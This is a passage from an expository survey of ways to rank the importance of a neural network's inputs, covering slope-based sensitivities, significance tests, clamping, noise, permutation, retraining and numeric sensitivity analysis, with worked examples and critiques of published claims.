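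The family has a mathematical justification. Suppose we change one input by a small amount that differs from case to case. We can combine the sizes of these changes into one total in many ways, and do the same for the resulting changes in the output. Pizarroso and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such totals, the largest possible ratio of total output change to total input change is either the maximum slope or $M_\alpha$ times a factor that is the same for every input. Each point on the curve therefore corresponds to some reasonable definition of total change, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one.

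Their main example uses 50,000 cases with eight standard normal inputs, of which three affect the output:

$$Y = X_1^2 + 2X_2 + \tfrac{1}{10}\sqrt[3]{X_3}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the exact averages are 1.60 for $X_1$, 2.00 for $X_2$ and 0.08 for $X_3$. The average for $X_1$ equals that for $X_2$ at $\alpha = 2$ and exceeds it at higher $\alpha$, because the slope $2X_1$ is steep in the tails. The average for $X_3$ starts close to zero but rises rapidly after $\alpha = 4$, because a cube root is extremely steep near zero. Pizarroso and colleagues conclude that $X_3$ is locally important and that the other methods they tried missed this.

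However, a steep slope over a very short distance changes the output little. The slope for $X_3$ exceeds that for $X_2$ only when $X_3$ is within about 0.002 of zero, which is true of fewer than one case in 500. Crossing this whole band changes the output by 0.026, while a change of one standard deviation in $X_2$ changes it by 2. The maximum slope for $X_3$ also depends on how close to zero the nearest case falls. A rising α-curve is a good reason to look at the cases with the steepest slopes before removing an input, but it doesn't prove that the input has a large effect there.

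In a network that predicted California house prices, longitude had the highest average sensitivities, followed by latitude, but latitude had the highest maximum. Pizarroso and colleagues suggest that a small step north or south may separate the first row of beach houses from the second. They argue that the high sensitivities make sense because prices vary strongly with location. But shuffling latitude or longitude among the cases made the network's predictions more accurate, which is hard to explain if the network had used location well. They suspected that their shuffling method had caused this. Another possibility is that the slopes were steep because the network fitted location badly.

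In data on 442 diabetes patients, body mass index ranked first at every $\alpha$, while blood pressure rose from fifth to second as $\alpha$ increased. This suggests blood pressure has an unusually strong effect on the predictions for some patients. In the journal version, which has the same title, Pizarroso Gonzalo, Alfaya Sánchez and colleagues (2025) used data on both Parkinson's disease and the California houses.

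The preprint also states that an input's α-curve is flat if and only if its effect is linear, but the worked network is a counterexample. The slope for $x_1$ has a size of 1.21 at all four points, so its curve is flat, yet the slope is positive at some points and negative at others. The curve uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish a slope of +1.21 from one of −1.21. The slope's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.21 show that its sign changes.

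### Where slopes mislead

Sensitivities handle some saturated units well. In the NeuralNetTools example from the previous section, the saturated hidden unit has a slope of about 0.00001 or less for every case, so it contributes almost nothing to the sensitivities. These are about −0.038 for $x_1$ and −0.032 for $x_2$, which gives the correct split of 54% to 46%.

The result is quite different if a unit is saturated at every case but at different ends of its curve. Take the network

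$$y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$$

where both inputs are always −1 or +1. Switching $x_1$ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2, and switching $x_2$ raises it by 0.2. But the tanh unit is flat at both ends, so the sensitivity to $x_1$ is only 0.00000008, compared with 0.1 for $x_2$. Every summary of the slopes makes $x_2$ more than a million times as important as $x_1$. Averages with a high $\alpha$ don't help, because none of the four cases lies on the steep part of the curve.

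Binary inputs are especially prone to this problem. A patient either smokes or doesn't, and the relevant quantity is the difference between the outputs for the two values. The slopes at the two values can be much smaller than this difference, as in the tanh example, or much larger. Suppose $x_1$ in the worked network is a binary variable coded as −0.5 and +0.5. Switching it doesn't change the output in any of the four cases, yet its root mean square sensitivity is 1.21. Pizarroso and colleagues say that α-curves also work for discrete inputs, because they describe the continuous network and not the data set. This is true of the network, but a user who wants to know whether smoking matters isn't interested in input values between smoking and not smoking.

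Slopes, like weights, can be compared between inputs only if the inputs are on a common scale. Changing floor area from square metres to square feet divides its mean squared slope by 116. The standard solution is to multiply each slope by the standard deviation of its input, or equivalently to standardise the inputs before training. The score then depends on how widely the input varies in the data. Age, for example, will score lower in a sample of students than in a sample of the whole population, even if the network's slopes are identical.

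A network can predict the right values and still have the wrong derivatives. Pizarroso and colleagues claim in the NeuralSens article that any network that predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, regardless of its structure and training, but this is false in general. The one-unit network $y = 0.959\tanh(x_2)$ fits the four cases as well as the worked network does, but its sensitivity to $x_1$ is 0 instead of ±1.21, and its sensitivity to $x_2$ is 0.754 instead of 0.967.

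More data reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is never more than 0.01 away from the line $y = x$, but its slope ranges from −9 to +11. Ordinary training seldom produces such rapid wiggles, and on the simulated data above, 50 random starts gave nearly the same summaries once the network had enough hidden units. So the claim is reasonable when the relationship is smooth and every region has plenty of data, but risky when the data are sparse or noisy.

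### Is the slope larger than chance?

A mean squared slope can't be negative, so even an irrelevant input almost always scores above zero. $X_3$ scored 0.0009 in the NeuralSens example. A significance test compares such a score with the scores that an irrelevant input would get by chance.

White and Racine developed tests of this kind in a 2001 article on foreign exchange rates. According to Horel and Giesecke, they derived the large-sample distributions of two test statistics and estimated them with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many artificial data sets resampled from the original. This is slow for neural networks. Horel and Giesecke's own test avoids it. Their null hypothesis is that the true function $f_0$, which the network tries to learn, is flat in the direction of input $j$:

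$$\lambda_j = \int \left(\frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 d\mu(x) = 0$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much each region of the input space counts. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, the natural estimate of $\lambda_j$ is the mean squared sensitivity. Rescaling the weights between layers can change Garson's shares but not the result of this test, because the test uses the function and not the individual weights.

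Horel and Giesecke prove that in large samples, under mild extra conditions, the suitably rescaled statistic follows a mixture of chi-square distributions, which are the distributions of sums of squared normal variables. Unlike most estimates, the statistic can't be roughly normally distributed around the true value, because under the null hypothesis that value is zero and all the error is squared.

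The proof needs strong assumptions. The network must have a single hidden layer of S-shaped units, and the number of units must grow with the number of cases, but not too fast. The inputs must have a joint density that is positive throughout a box, which excludes binary inputs and exact duplicates. The true function must also be very smooth, with a bound on the average squared size of its derivatives up to an order of about half the number of inputs plus two. With 68 inputs, that order is 36. The bound is partly meant to exclude rapid wiggles like those of the sine function above.

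Horel and Giesecke tested the method on simulated data with eight inputs, spread uniformly between −1 and +1, and 100,000 training cases. The output was a constant plus the terms in the table and a little noise. The last column gives the increase in error when they left out the input and trained a new network:

| Input | Term in the output | True mean squared slope | Network's mean squared slope | Increase in error without the input |
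|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $X_1^2$ | 1.333 | 1.31 | 0.089 |
| $X_2$, $X_3$ | $X_2X_3$ | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.112 |
| $X_4$ | $\cos X_4$ | 0.273 | 0.267 | 0.021 |
| $X_5$, $X_6$ | $e^{X_5X_6}$ | 0.487 | 0.48 | 0.130 |
| $X_7$ | $0.1X_7$ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| $X_8$ | none | 0 | 0.000004 | 0.000003 |

The network's slopes are close to the true ones, but $X_1$ ranks first by slope and only fifth by the increase in error. $X_1^2$ is steep near −1 and +1, where its slope reaches 2 in absolute value, but its value only ranges from 0 to 1. The product $X_2X_3$ is less steep on average but ranges from −1 to +1, so the network's error increases more without it.

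In 250 repetitions at the 5% level, the test detected all seven relevant inputs every time, while a standard t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only $X_7$. The test declared the irrelevant input $X_8$ significant in 35% of the repetitions when Horel and Giesecke computed the significance threshold with a truncated series, and in none when they approximated the space of possible functions by 500 random networks. The correct rate is 5%, so the second threshold is too high and the test could miss weak effects, although Horel and Giesecke call this result perfect. The simulation could hardly show this problem, because the noise was tiny and the sample large.

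Horel and Giesecke applied the second version to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 standardised inputs. They list only four inputs as insignificant. With so many cases, a significant effect need not be large, so the size of an input's statistic is more useful than whether it passes the test. The previous sale price came first (1.64), followed by land area (1.62) and the month of the sale (1.34). The house's floor area scored only 0.06. They attribute the month's high score to seasonal demand. But the month is a whole number from 1 to 12, which violates the assumption of a continuous density, and its slopes describe the network's behaviour between months.

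Mandel and Barnett use a permutation test instead of the large-sample theory. They shuffle the values of one input among the cases, train a new network on the shuffled data and record its mean squared slope with respect to that input. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of these mean squared slopes that exceed the one from the unshuffled data. The test requires retraining for every shuffle, and it assumes that the tested input is uncorrelated with the others, because shuffling destroys any correlation.

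Their second test addresses how much a slope must vary before we call the effect nonlinear, a threshold missing from the NeuralSens rules. They fit a statistical model in which the tested input can only have a linear effect, generate artificial outputs by shuffling the model's errors, and retrain the network on these outputs. If the original network's slopes vary more systematically than those of the retrained networks, they conclude that the effect is nonlinear. In 300 simulations with 500 cases each, the test wrongly rejected a linear effect 5% of the time, as intended. It detected quadratic and cubic effects every time, an absolute-value effect in 94% of simulations and a sine wave in 86%.

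Both approaches give one result per input for the whole data set. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) can also use the slope as its test statistic, but it can test an input's significance within a region of the data or for a single case. This suits an input like the temperature in Madrid, whose effect depends on the season.

Several newer tests don't use derivatives. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a p-value for each input from an estimated matrix that compresses the inputs into fewer variables. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) examines how the output changes when the inputs are modified. Giesecke and Horel also moved away from derivatives in *AICO* (2025), written with Jirachotkulthorn. Their test replaces an input's value with its mean and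 records how much the prediction error grows in each test case. For a binary input, it switches to the other value, which avoids slopes at values that never occur. If the error grows in clearly more than half of the cases, the input is significant. The p-values are exact for any sample size and any type of model, and the method requires no retraining.

In each of ten simulated experiments, using half a million test cases, the AICO test identified all twelve relevant inputs and none of the seven irrelevant ones. Giesecke and colleagues base the test on the median case, which protects it against outliers but makes it miss rare effects. An input that determines the prediction for 10% of patients and has no effect on the others will fail the test, however large its effect on that 10%.

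## Importance as the damage done when an input is fixed, disturbed or removed

Researchers were ranking the inputs of neural networks by the growth in prediction error long before the AICO test. If a network relies on an input, its error should grow once that input carries no information. An analyst can remove the information by fixing the input at one value, adding noise to it, shuffling it among the cases, or deleting it and training a new network. All these methods run the network itself, so they account for biases and saturated units.

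### Clamping

Wang, Jones and Partridge (2000), in *Assessing the Impact of Input Features in a Feedforward Neural Network*, introduced the clamping technique. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the inputs and record its error on a set of cases.
2. Set one input to a fixed value, usually its mean, in every case. Leave the other inputs and the weights as they are, run the network again and record the new error.
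3. Restore that input and repeat the second step for each of the others.
4. Rank the inputs by how much the error grew.

With the mean squared error, the score of input $i$ is

$$\Delta E_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(t_n - y(x_n^{(i)})\right)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(t_n - y(x_n)\right)^2$$

where $t_n$ is the target for case $n$ and $x_n^{(i)}$ is the same case with input $i$ set to the fixed value.

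Clamping works on the saturated network for which derivatives failed, $y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$, where both inputs are always −1 or +1. Setting $x_1$ to its mean of 0 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1.00, while setting $x_2$ to its mean of 0 raises it only to 0.01.

Wang and colleagues wanted to identify the significant inputs before anyone had preprocessed the data well enough to train a high-performance network. This would save a lot of work, but only if a mediocre network already gives the right ranking. They therefore varied the network's architecture, the training parameters and the subset of the data on several real-world problems. In their abstract, they report that the rankings were much the same each time, but they do not quantify the agreement. They also tested Tchaban's weight product in the same way and found it unreliable.

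Wang and colleagues inferred from the stable rankings that clamping ranks "an inherent property of the available data" and not a property of any particular network. Stability is useful, since nobody could act on a ranking that changed with the number of hidden units. But networks that start from small random weights and learn by the same algorithm may resemble each other more than the data require. The worked network and the one-unit network $y = 0.959\tanh(x_2)$ have the same outputs on the four cases. Clamping $x_1$ at its mean of 0 raises the error by 0.232 in the worked network but does not change it in the one-unit network, so the score depends on which network is used.

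Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that an input can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another. They propose reporting an input's model class reliance, which is the range of its importance across all accurate models of a given type. When the importance of $x_1$ is measured by clamping, that range extends at least from 0 to 0.232. Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to criminal records from Broward County to study how far predictions of reoffending rely on sex and race, and they suggest it for cases where the real model is a company secret. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues likewise warn that researchers who each analyse one good model of the same data may reach conflicting conclusions. Data that contain two copies of the same input are an even harder test for Wang's inference.

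Wang applied clamping to risk factors in *Identifying Salient Risk Factors by Clamping Neural Networks* (2001). The three researchers also compared it with other ranking methods in *Identification of Feature-Salience* (2000) and *A Comparative Study of Feature-Salience Ranking Techniques* (2001).

### Trouble with the mean

Clamping $x_1$ at 0 in the worked network changes the output from ±0.443 to ±0.924, so every case is wrong by 0.481 and the squared error grows by 0.232. When we clamp $x_2$ at 0, the two hidden units cancel and the output is 0, so every case is wrong by 0.443 and the squared error grows by 0.196. Clamping therefore ranks $x_1$ first, although the output is the same for both values that $x_1$ takes in the data.

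The reason is that $x_1$ is always −0.5 or +0.5 in the data, so the data don't constrain what the network does in between. Clamping $x_1$ at its mean of 0 moves the four cases to two new points in this gap, one for each value of $x_2$, and measures the error there as if the old targets still applied. If we clamp $x_1$ at +0.5 or −0.5 instead, the error stays at zero. The score of 0.232 correctly describes how this network responds to $x_1 = 0$, which would matter to someone who planned to use it on such values, but it doesn't describe how the network makes its predictions on the data.

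Some methods set the input to zero. *Efficient Wrapper Feature Selection using Autoencoder and Model Based Elimination* (2019) does this to find and remove the inputs that contribute least to the network's performance. The method first standardises the inputs, so setting one to zero is the same as clamping it to its mean. Without standardisation, zero can lie far outside the data. For example, a network that predicts outcomes for hospital patients would be given a body temperature of 0 °C.

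### Adding noise

Adding random noise to an input damages its information without destroying it. Scardi and Harding did this in *Developing an empirical model of phytoplankton primary production*, using a network that predicted the daily carbon uptake of microscopic algae in Chesapeake Bay. The network had twelve inputs and five hidden units. They developed it on 326 measurements, and it explained about 55% of the variance. Their article is in the journal issue that opens with Lek and Guegan (1999), *Artificial neural networks as a tool in ecological modelling, an introduction*.

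Scardi and Harding had scaled every input to run from 0 to 1. They added noise to one input at a time, starting with random values between −0.1 and +0.1 and going up to values between −0.5 and +0.5. They then expressed the growth in the mean squared error as a percentage of the original error. At the highest noise level, the results for the leading inputs were:

| Input | Growth in error |
|---|---|
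| Total chlorophyll in the sunlit layer | more than 100% |
| Depth of the water | 40% |
| Chlorophyll at the surface | 37% |
| Depth of the sunlit layer | 37% |
| Sunlight at the surface | 36% |

Salinity was the least important input. At the lowest noise level, which was similar to the measurement error, the network's error grew by less than 5%. Adding noise to some of the weak inputs slightly reduced the error. The ranking of the inputs changed little as the noise increased.

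The highest noise level produced many impossible cases. The scale for water depth ran from 0 to 45 metres, so the noise could shift a depth by 22 metres and make it negative. Scardi and Harding thought it a good sign that the ranking still made ecological sense despite such unlikely inputs. However, they had calculated the top-ranked input, total chlorophyll, by multiplying the surface chlorophyll by the depth of the sunlit layer, and both of these were also inputs. Noise in the total alone breaks this relationship. A new network without the total could in principle reconstruct it from the other two inputs, so the model may not need its top-ranked input.

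When the noise is small and the network fits the data closely, this method gives nearly the same ranking as the derivatives. An input with noise of variance $\tau^2$ moves the output by its slope times the noise, so

$$\Delta E_i \approx \tau^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_{in}^2$$

which is the squared root mean square sensitivity times a constant. In the worked network, where each input has a range of 1, noise between −0.1 and +0.1 raises the error by 0.0048 for $x_1$ and 0.0031 for $x_2$. Noise between −0.5 and +0.5 raises it by 0.084 and 0.078. The input $x_1$ stays ahead because the noise moves it off the two values at which its effects cancel.

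The ranking can also depend on the noise level. In the saturated network $y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$, each input has a range of 2. With noise of up to a tenth of the range in either direction, $x_1$ never leaves the flat part of the curve, so its score is practically zero and $x_2$ ranks first with 0.00013. With noise of up to half the range, $x_1$ sometimes reaches the steep part and ranks first, with 0.019 against 0.0033. Trying several levels, as Scardi and Harding did, is therefore sensible.

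*Unsupervised learning for local structure detection in colloidal systems* (2019) applies both noise and clamping, which it calls the "improved stepwise" method, to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs after passing them through a narrow layer. The noise levels were 10% and 50% of each input. An input's relative importance is the increase in error caused by disturbing or clamping it, divided by the sum of these increases over all inputs. These shares are easy to read, but if noise in a weak input happens to reduce the error, that input's share is negative and the shares make little sense.

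Zeng and Yeung (2003), in *A Quantified Sensitivity Measure for Multilayer Perceptron to Input Perturbation*, calculated the effect of a disturbance with formulas instead of adding random noise. They define sensitivity as the expected deviation of the output for a given expected deviation $\Delta x$ of the inputs, averaged over all input patterns in a continuous interval. In symbols, this is

$$S = E\,\big|\,y(x+\Delta x) - y(x)\,\big|$$

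Zeng and Yeung start with a single unit and derive approximate formulas for how far its output moves. A second algorithm then combines the units to get the sensitivity of the whole network. In computer simulations, the formulas agreed well with the measured deviations. The measure needs no targets because it concerns the output, not the error. But it averages over a continuous interval, so it includes combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as those with $x_1 = 0$ in the worked network. Zeng and Yeung proposed the measure for evaluating a network's performance. Using it to rank inputs would require disturbing them one at a time.

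### Drawing a profile

The growth in error is a single number, so it can't show whether the output rises, falls or peaks as an input increases. In the mid-1990s, the ecologist Sovan Lek and his colleagues developed a method that plots the output across an input's whole range. *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks*, a blog post that presents the method in the statistics language R, explains the steps. The analyst moves one input from its minimum to its maximum in, for example, 100 steps and records the output at each step, while holding all the other inputs at their minimums. The analyst then repeats this with the other inputs held at their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles and at their maximums, which gives six curves for each input.

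If the six curves differ only in height, the input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs. Differences in shape indicate an interaction. In the worked network, the profile of $x_1$ with $x_2$ at +0.5 is a hill that rises from 0.44 to 0.92 and falls back to 0.44. With $x_2$ at −0.5, it is a valley of the same size. With $x_2$ at its mean of 0, the profile is flat at zero. An analyst who fixed the other inputs only at their means would conclude that $x_1$ has no effect, although clamping at the mean suggests the opposite.

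The method works with any model that makes predictions, and calculating the profiles doesn't require targets. Its weakness is that it sets all the other inputs to their minimum or maximum together. If tall patients tend to be heavy and older patients tend to exercise less, few real patients have the lowest height, weight, age and amount of exercise at once.

### Shuffling the values

Permutation importance does not require choosing a fixed value for the input. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it also works with neural networks. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases, runs the trained network and records how much the error grows, usually averaging over several shuffles. Shuffling keeps the input's real values but breaks their connection with the target and the other inputs.

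In the worked network, exchanging −0.5 and +0.5 in $x_1$ never changes the output, so the permutation importance of $x_1$ is 0. When we shuffle $x_2$, on average half the cases receive a value with the wrong sign. Their outputs are wrong by 0.886, a squared error of 0.785, so the mean squared error over all cases is 0.393. Permutation therefore ranks $x_2$ first, whereas clamping at the mean ranks $x_1$ first.

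The two methods are closely related, however. Over all possible shuffles, each case receives every observed value of the input equally often. The expected permutation importance is therefore the average of $N$ clamping results, one for each observed value:

$$PI_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \Delta E_i(x_{im})$$

Here $\Delta E_i(a)$ is the increase in error when input $i$ is clamped at the value $a$. For $x_1$, the increase is 0 at both −0.5 and +0.5, so the average increase is also 0.

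In a linear network trained by least squares, clamping and permutation rank the inputs in the same order, but the permutation scores are twice as large. If an input has slope $w$ and variance $\sigma^2$, clamping it at the mean raises the mean squared error on the training data by $w^2\sigma^2$, and permuting it raises the error by $2w^2\sigma^2$. This is because the shuffled value and the true value are separate draws from the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. The scores for $x_2$ in the worked network, 0.196 for clamping and 0.393 for permutation, show the same ratio. A clamping score from one article is therefore not comparable with a permutation score from another.

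*Opening the black box of neural nets* (2018), a particle physics study, describes a variant that measures the effect on the output and so needs no targets. It replaces one input with another value from the data, records the average absolute change in the output, and divides this by the output's standard deviation. For the worked network, the result is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The same calculation for the first hidden unit gives 0.95 for $x_1$ and 0.31 for $x_2$, so this unit depends mostly on an input that has no effect on the final output in these cases. The method treats the inputs as independent, as the paper states.

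Permutation needs that assumption too. In the worked network, shuffling creates no new points only because the four cases already contain every combination of the two inputs. If the inputs were a child's age and weight, shuffling could produce a two-year-old who weighs 70 kilograms, and the network would have to extrapolate. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, therefore argue against all methods that permute an input and predict with the existing model. They say these methods are popular because they are fast and need only a trained model's outputs.

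### Yes/no inputs

Montaño and Palmer object that clamping an input to its mean doesn't suit categorical inputs, because the mean is not a value that such an input can take. If smokers are coded 1 and non-smokers 0, for example, no patient can have a value of 0.5.

A network with one input shows how much this can matter. Let half the patients be smokers, let the target be 1 for smokers and 0 for the rest, and let the network compute

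$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-\theta)}}$$

With $\theta = 0.5$ or $\theta = 0.3$, the output is within 0.003 of the target for every patient, so the two values fit the data almost equally well. Clamping the input to its mean, $x = 0.5$, gives an output of 0.50 in the first network and 0.98 in the second. This raises the mean squared error by 0.25 in the first and 0.48 in the second, although the two networks give nearly the same output for every real patient.

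One possible remedy is to clamp the input at each category in turn. If we make everyone a non-smoker, the smokers' predictions are wrong by 1 and the error grows by 0.50. If we make everyone a smoker, the error also grows by 0.50. Both results are the same for the two values of $\theta$. The scores differ when the categories differ in size, so with 10% smokers, the error grows by 0.10 if everyone becomes a non-smoker and by 0.90 if everyone becomes a smoker. Weighting each increase by the frequency of the category we clamp to gives 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18, which is the permutation importance.

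When a categorical variable is dummy-coded as several inputs, the analyst has to clamp or shuffle those inputs together. Otherwise, the network may receive an impossible combination, such as a car coded as both red and green.

Masters (2014), in *Practical Neural Network Recipies in C++*, a reissue of his 1993 handbook, describes a similar procedure for classifiers. The analyst clamps an input at one extreme and then at the other, and checks whether the output for a class tends to be higher in one of the two runs. Masters contrasts this with clamping at an intermediate level, so the basic idea probably predates the 2000 paper. He calls the procedure "a dangerous technique" because inputs interact in unpredictable ways. For example, suppose $y = x_1x_2$ and the data contain all four combinations of −1 and +1. The average output is 0 whether we clamp $x_1$ at −1 or at +1, so $x_1$ appears irrelevant.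 Recording the error case by case avoids this problem, because half the outputs have the wrong sign in each run and the mean squared error grows by 2.

### Removing an input and retraining

The most direct way to test whether an accurate model needs an input is to delete that input, train a new network on the remaining inputs and compare the errors. A network trained without $x_1$ can still reproduce all four targets of the worked network, so the error does not grow. If $x_2$ is deleted instead, the remaining input gives no information about the target, so the best prediction is 0 for every case and the error grows by 0.196.

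*Performing Feature Selection with Multilayer Perceptrons* tests whether it is worth retraining the network with each input temporarily removed before deciding which one to drop. In the experiments, the inputs selected this way led to significantly better performance, which made the procedure worth the extra computation. The article describes the idea as quite intuitive, though hardly anyone had used it in practice. Less intuitively, deliberately overtraining the networks could work as well as stopping the training early.

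Retraining without an input measures how much that input helps prediction from the data, which isn't always what the analyst needs to know. If an auditor wants to know whether a bank's current network uses applicants' postcodes, the accuracy of a different network trained without them won't help. A retrained network may also be slightly better or worse than the original just because it started from different random weights, and this difference can be larger than the effect of a weak input. The analyst then has to train several networks for each input and average the results.

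Egmont-Petersen, Talmon and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons*, connected the quick methods with retraining. They defined several measures of an input's contribution to a classifier and proved that each gives a lower bound on the accuracy a classifier can reach when rebuilt without that input.

Clamping shows why such a bound is plausible. If input $i$ always has the value $a$, it adds a constant $w_{ij}a$ to the net input of each hidden unit $j$. We can delete the input and add this constant to the unit's bias without changing the clamped network's outputs. The result is a network without input $i$, so retraining can start from it, and the best network without that input must be at least as good. The same holds for shuffling, because random values unrelated to the case can't help a classifier beat the best one that uses only the other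 inputs.

Suppose a classifier is right in 90% of cases and clamping an input reduces this to 88%. The best possible classifier without that input is then right in at least 88% of cases, so dropping the input is fairly safe. If clamping reduces accuracy to 55%, we know only that the best classifier without the input reaches at least 55%, and it might still reach 90%. A small increase in error is therefore good evidence that an input can be dropped, but a large increase doesn't prove that it is needed. A classifier trained on limited data may fall short of these bounds.

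The same reasoning works for the mean squared error, where the growth after clamping or shuffling is an upper limit on the growth after ideal retraining. The worked network respects it:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping at the mean | 0.232 | 0.196 |
| Permutation | 0 | 0.393 |
| Removal with retraining | 0 | 0.196 |

Permutation gives the exact answer for $x_1$, and clamping gives it for $x_2$. Since every such score is an upper limit, an analyst who wants to know which inputs are dispensable can try several replacements and keep the smallest growth for each input. Here that would give 0 for $x_1$ and 0.196 for $x_2$ without retraining.

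In experiments on artificial classification tasks, Egmont-Petersen and colleagues found that a measure they call replaceability gave the tightest bounds. Replaceability and another measure, expected influence, both ranked the inputs well. They also developed a way to prune inputs while keeping most of what the network has learned in its weights.

### What the methods cost

Most of the computation comes from running cases through the network. The table gives rough figures for 20 inputs and 1,000 cases, assuming that training takes 1,000 rounds through the data and that each case takes about three times as much computation in training as in prediction, because the program also has to calculate the derivatives.

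| Method | Equivalent number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Profiles, six curves of 100 steps per input | 12,000 |
| Clamping | 21,000 |
| Noise at five levels | 101,000 |
| Permutation, 50 shuffles per input | 1 million |
| Removal, one retraining per input | 60 million |

On a computer that makes a million predictions a second, clamping takes 0.02 seconds and retraining takes a minute, a difference that hardly matters today for a small network. But if a network takes a week to train, retraining it 20 times would take about five months, while clamping would still need only 21 passes through the data.

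The computation needed for retraining grows quickly if the analyst also wants to measure the importance of groups of inputs. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs and about a million subsets, and each subset would need its own network. *Nonparametric variable importance using an augmented neural network with multi-task learning* proposes training one enlarged network that estimates the importance of many subsets at once. The method is meant to measure importance in the process that generated the data, as retraining does.

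## Importance as the slope between group averages

Clamping and derivatives can both mislead when an input is a yes/no variable. In *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, Montaño and Palmer (2003) proposed numeric sensitivity analysis (NSA), a measure meant to work for both continuous and categorical inputs. NSA compares the network's average output between groups of real cases. It is an improved version of the analysis their group had used on a network trained to predict ecstasy use among young Europeans from 25 questionnaire items.

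### From sorted cases to one number

To score a continuous input $i$, the analyst runs all the cases through the trained network and then takes these steps:

1. Sort the cases by their value of input $i$, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into $G$ groups of about equal size. The best number depends on how many cases there are and how complex the relation is, but Montaño and Palmer find about 30 sufficient in most cases.
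3. Calculate the average input $\bar x_r$ and the average output $\bar y_r$ in each group $r$.
4. Calculate the slope between each group and the next.
5. Average the slopes, weighting each by the distance it covers along the input.

The slope between groups $r$ and $r+1$ is

$$NSA_i(r) = \frac{\bar y_{r+1} - \bar y_r}{\bar x_{r+1} - \bar x_r}$$

and the weighted average, which serves as the importance score, is

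$$E(NSA_i) = \sum_{r=1}^{G-1} NSA_i(r)\;\frac{\bar x_{r+1} - \bar x_r}{\bar x_G - \bar x_1}$$

Suppose three groups have average inputs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and average outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The slopes between neighboring groups are 0.5 and 1.5. Both span an input distance of 0.4, so they have equal weight and the score is their mean, 1.0. Montaño and Palmer also report the standard deviation of the slopes, calculated with the same weights, which is 0.5 here.

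A binary input has only two values, so the cases form two groups and there is a single slope:

$$E(NSA_i) = \frac{\bar y(x_i^{max}) - \bar y(x_i^{min})}{x_i^{max} - x_i^{min}}$$

With smokers coded 1 and non-smokers 0, the slope is the average output for smokers minus the average output for non-smokers. A single slope has no standard deviation. For a variable with more than two categories, the analyst scores each dummy input as a binary variable and adds up the absolute values.

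In the worked network, each input is either +0.5 or −0.5. The output averages 0 at both values of $x_1$, so $x_1$ scores 0. It averages +0.443 when $x_2$ is +0.5 and −0.443 when $x_2$ is −0.5. These input values are one unit apart, so $x_2$ scores 0.886. The method also works for the saturated network $y = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.1x_2$, where derivatives failed. If the four combinations of −1 and +1 are equally common, $x_1$ scores 1.0 and $x_2$ scores 0.1.

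Montaño and Palmer recommend rescaling inputs and outputs to the same range, such as 0 to 1. They claim that the score then lies between −1 and +1, which makes it easier to interpret than an unbounded derivative. These limits hold for a binary input as long as the outputs stay in the shared range, but the score for a continuous input can exceed them. If the average input is 0.1 in the lowest group and 0.9 in the highest, and the average output rises from 0 to 1 between them, the score is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

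### Four simulated data sets

Montaño and Palmer compared NSA with Garson's shares, the weight product and the mean derivative on four simulated data sets of 1,000 cases. Each set had three inputs. $X_1$ was irrelevant, $X_2$ had a moderate effect and $X_3$ had the strongest effect. Correlations between the inputs ranged from 0 to 0.35.

| Data set | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all continuous | $0.0183\,e^{4X_2} + \tanh(X_3)$ plus noise |
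| 2 | all binary | binary |
| 3 | all with three categories | binary |
| 4 | $X_1$ with three categories, $X_2$ binary, $X_3$ continuous | $2.5\,e^{-1.5X_3}$, plus 0.75 if $X_2 = 1$, plus noise |

For data sets 2 and 3, Montaño and Palmer set the strength of the output's association with each input instead of defining the output by a formula. They used two standard measures of association: the Phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two binary variables, and Cramér's V, a similar index for variables with more categories.

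Montaño and Palmer used 500 cases for training, 250 for validation and 250 for testing. The networks had two tanh hidden units and a linear output. For each data set, they trained networks from different starting weights and kept the one that did best on the validation cases. The importance scores therefore describe one network per data set and don't show how much they would vary between networks. The table gives the scores for the first two data sets, with standard deviations in brackets.

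| | Garson | Weight product | Mean derivative | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data set 1** | | | | |
| $X_1$ | 1.4% | 0.009 (0.025) | 0.005 (0.003) | 0.035 (2.855) |
| $X_2$ | 23.3% | 0.374 (0.366) | 0.199 (0.038) | 0.143 (2.600) |
| $X_3$ | 75.3% | 3.194 (3.906) | 1.376 (0.665) | 0.977 (0.877) |
| **Data set 2** | | | | |
| $X_1$ | 9.3% | −0.254 (0.647) | −0.016 (0.008) | 0.013 |
| $X_2$ | 32.8% | 0.378 (0.438) | 0.338 (0.091) | 0.378 |
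| $X_3$ | 57.9% | 0.450 (0.458) | 0.527 (0.138) | 0.606 |

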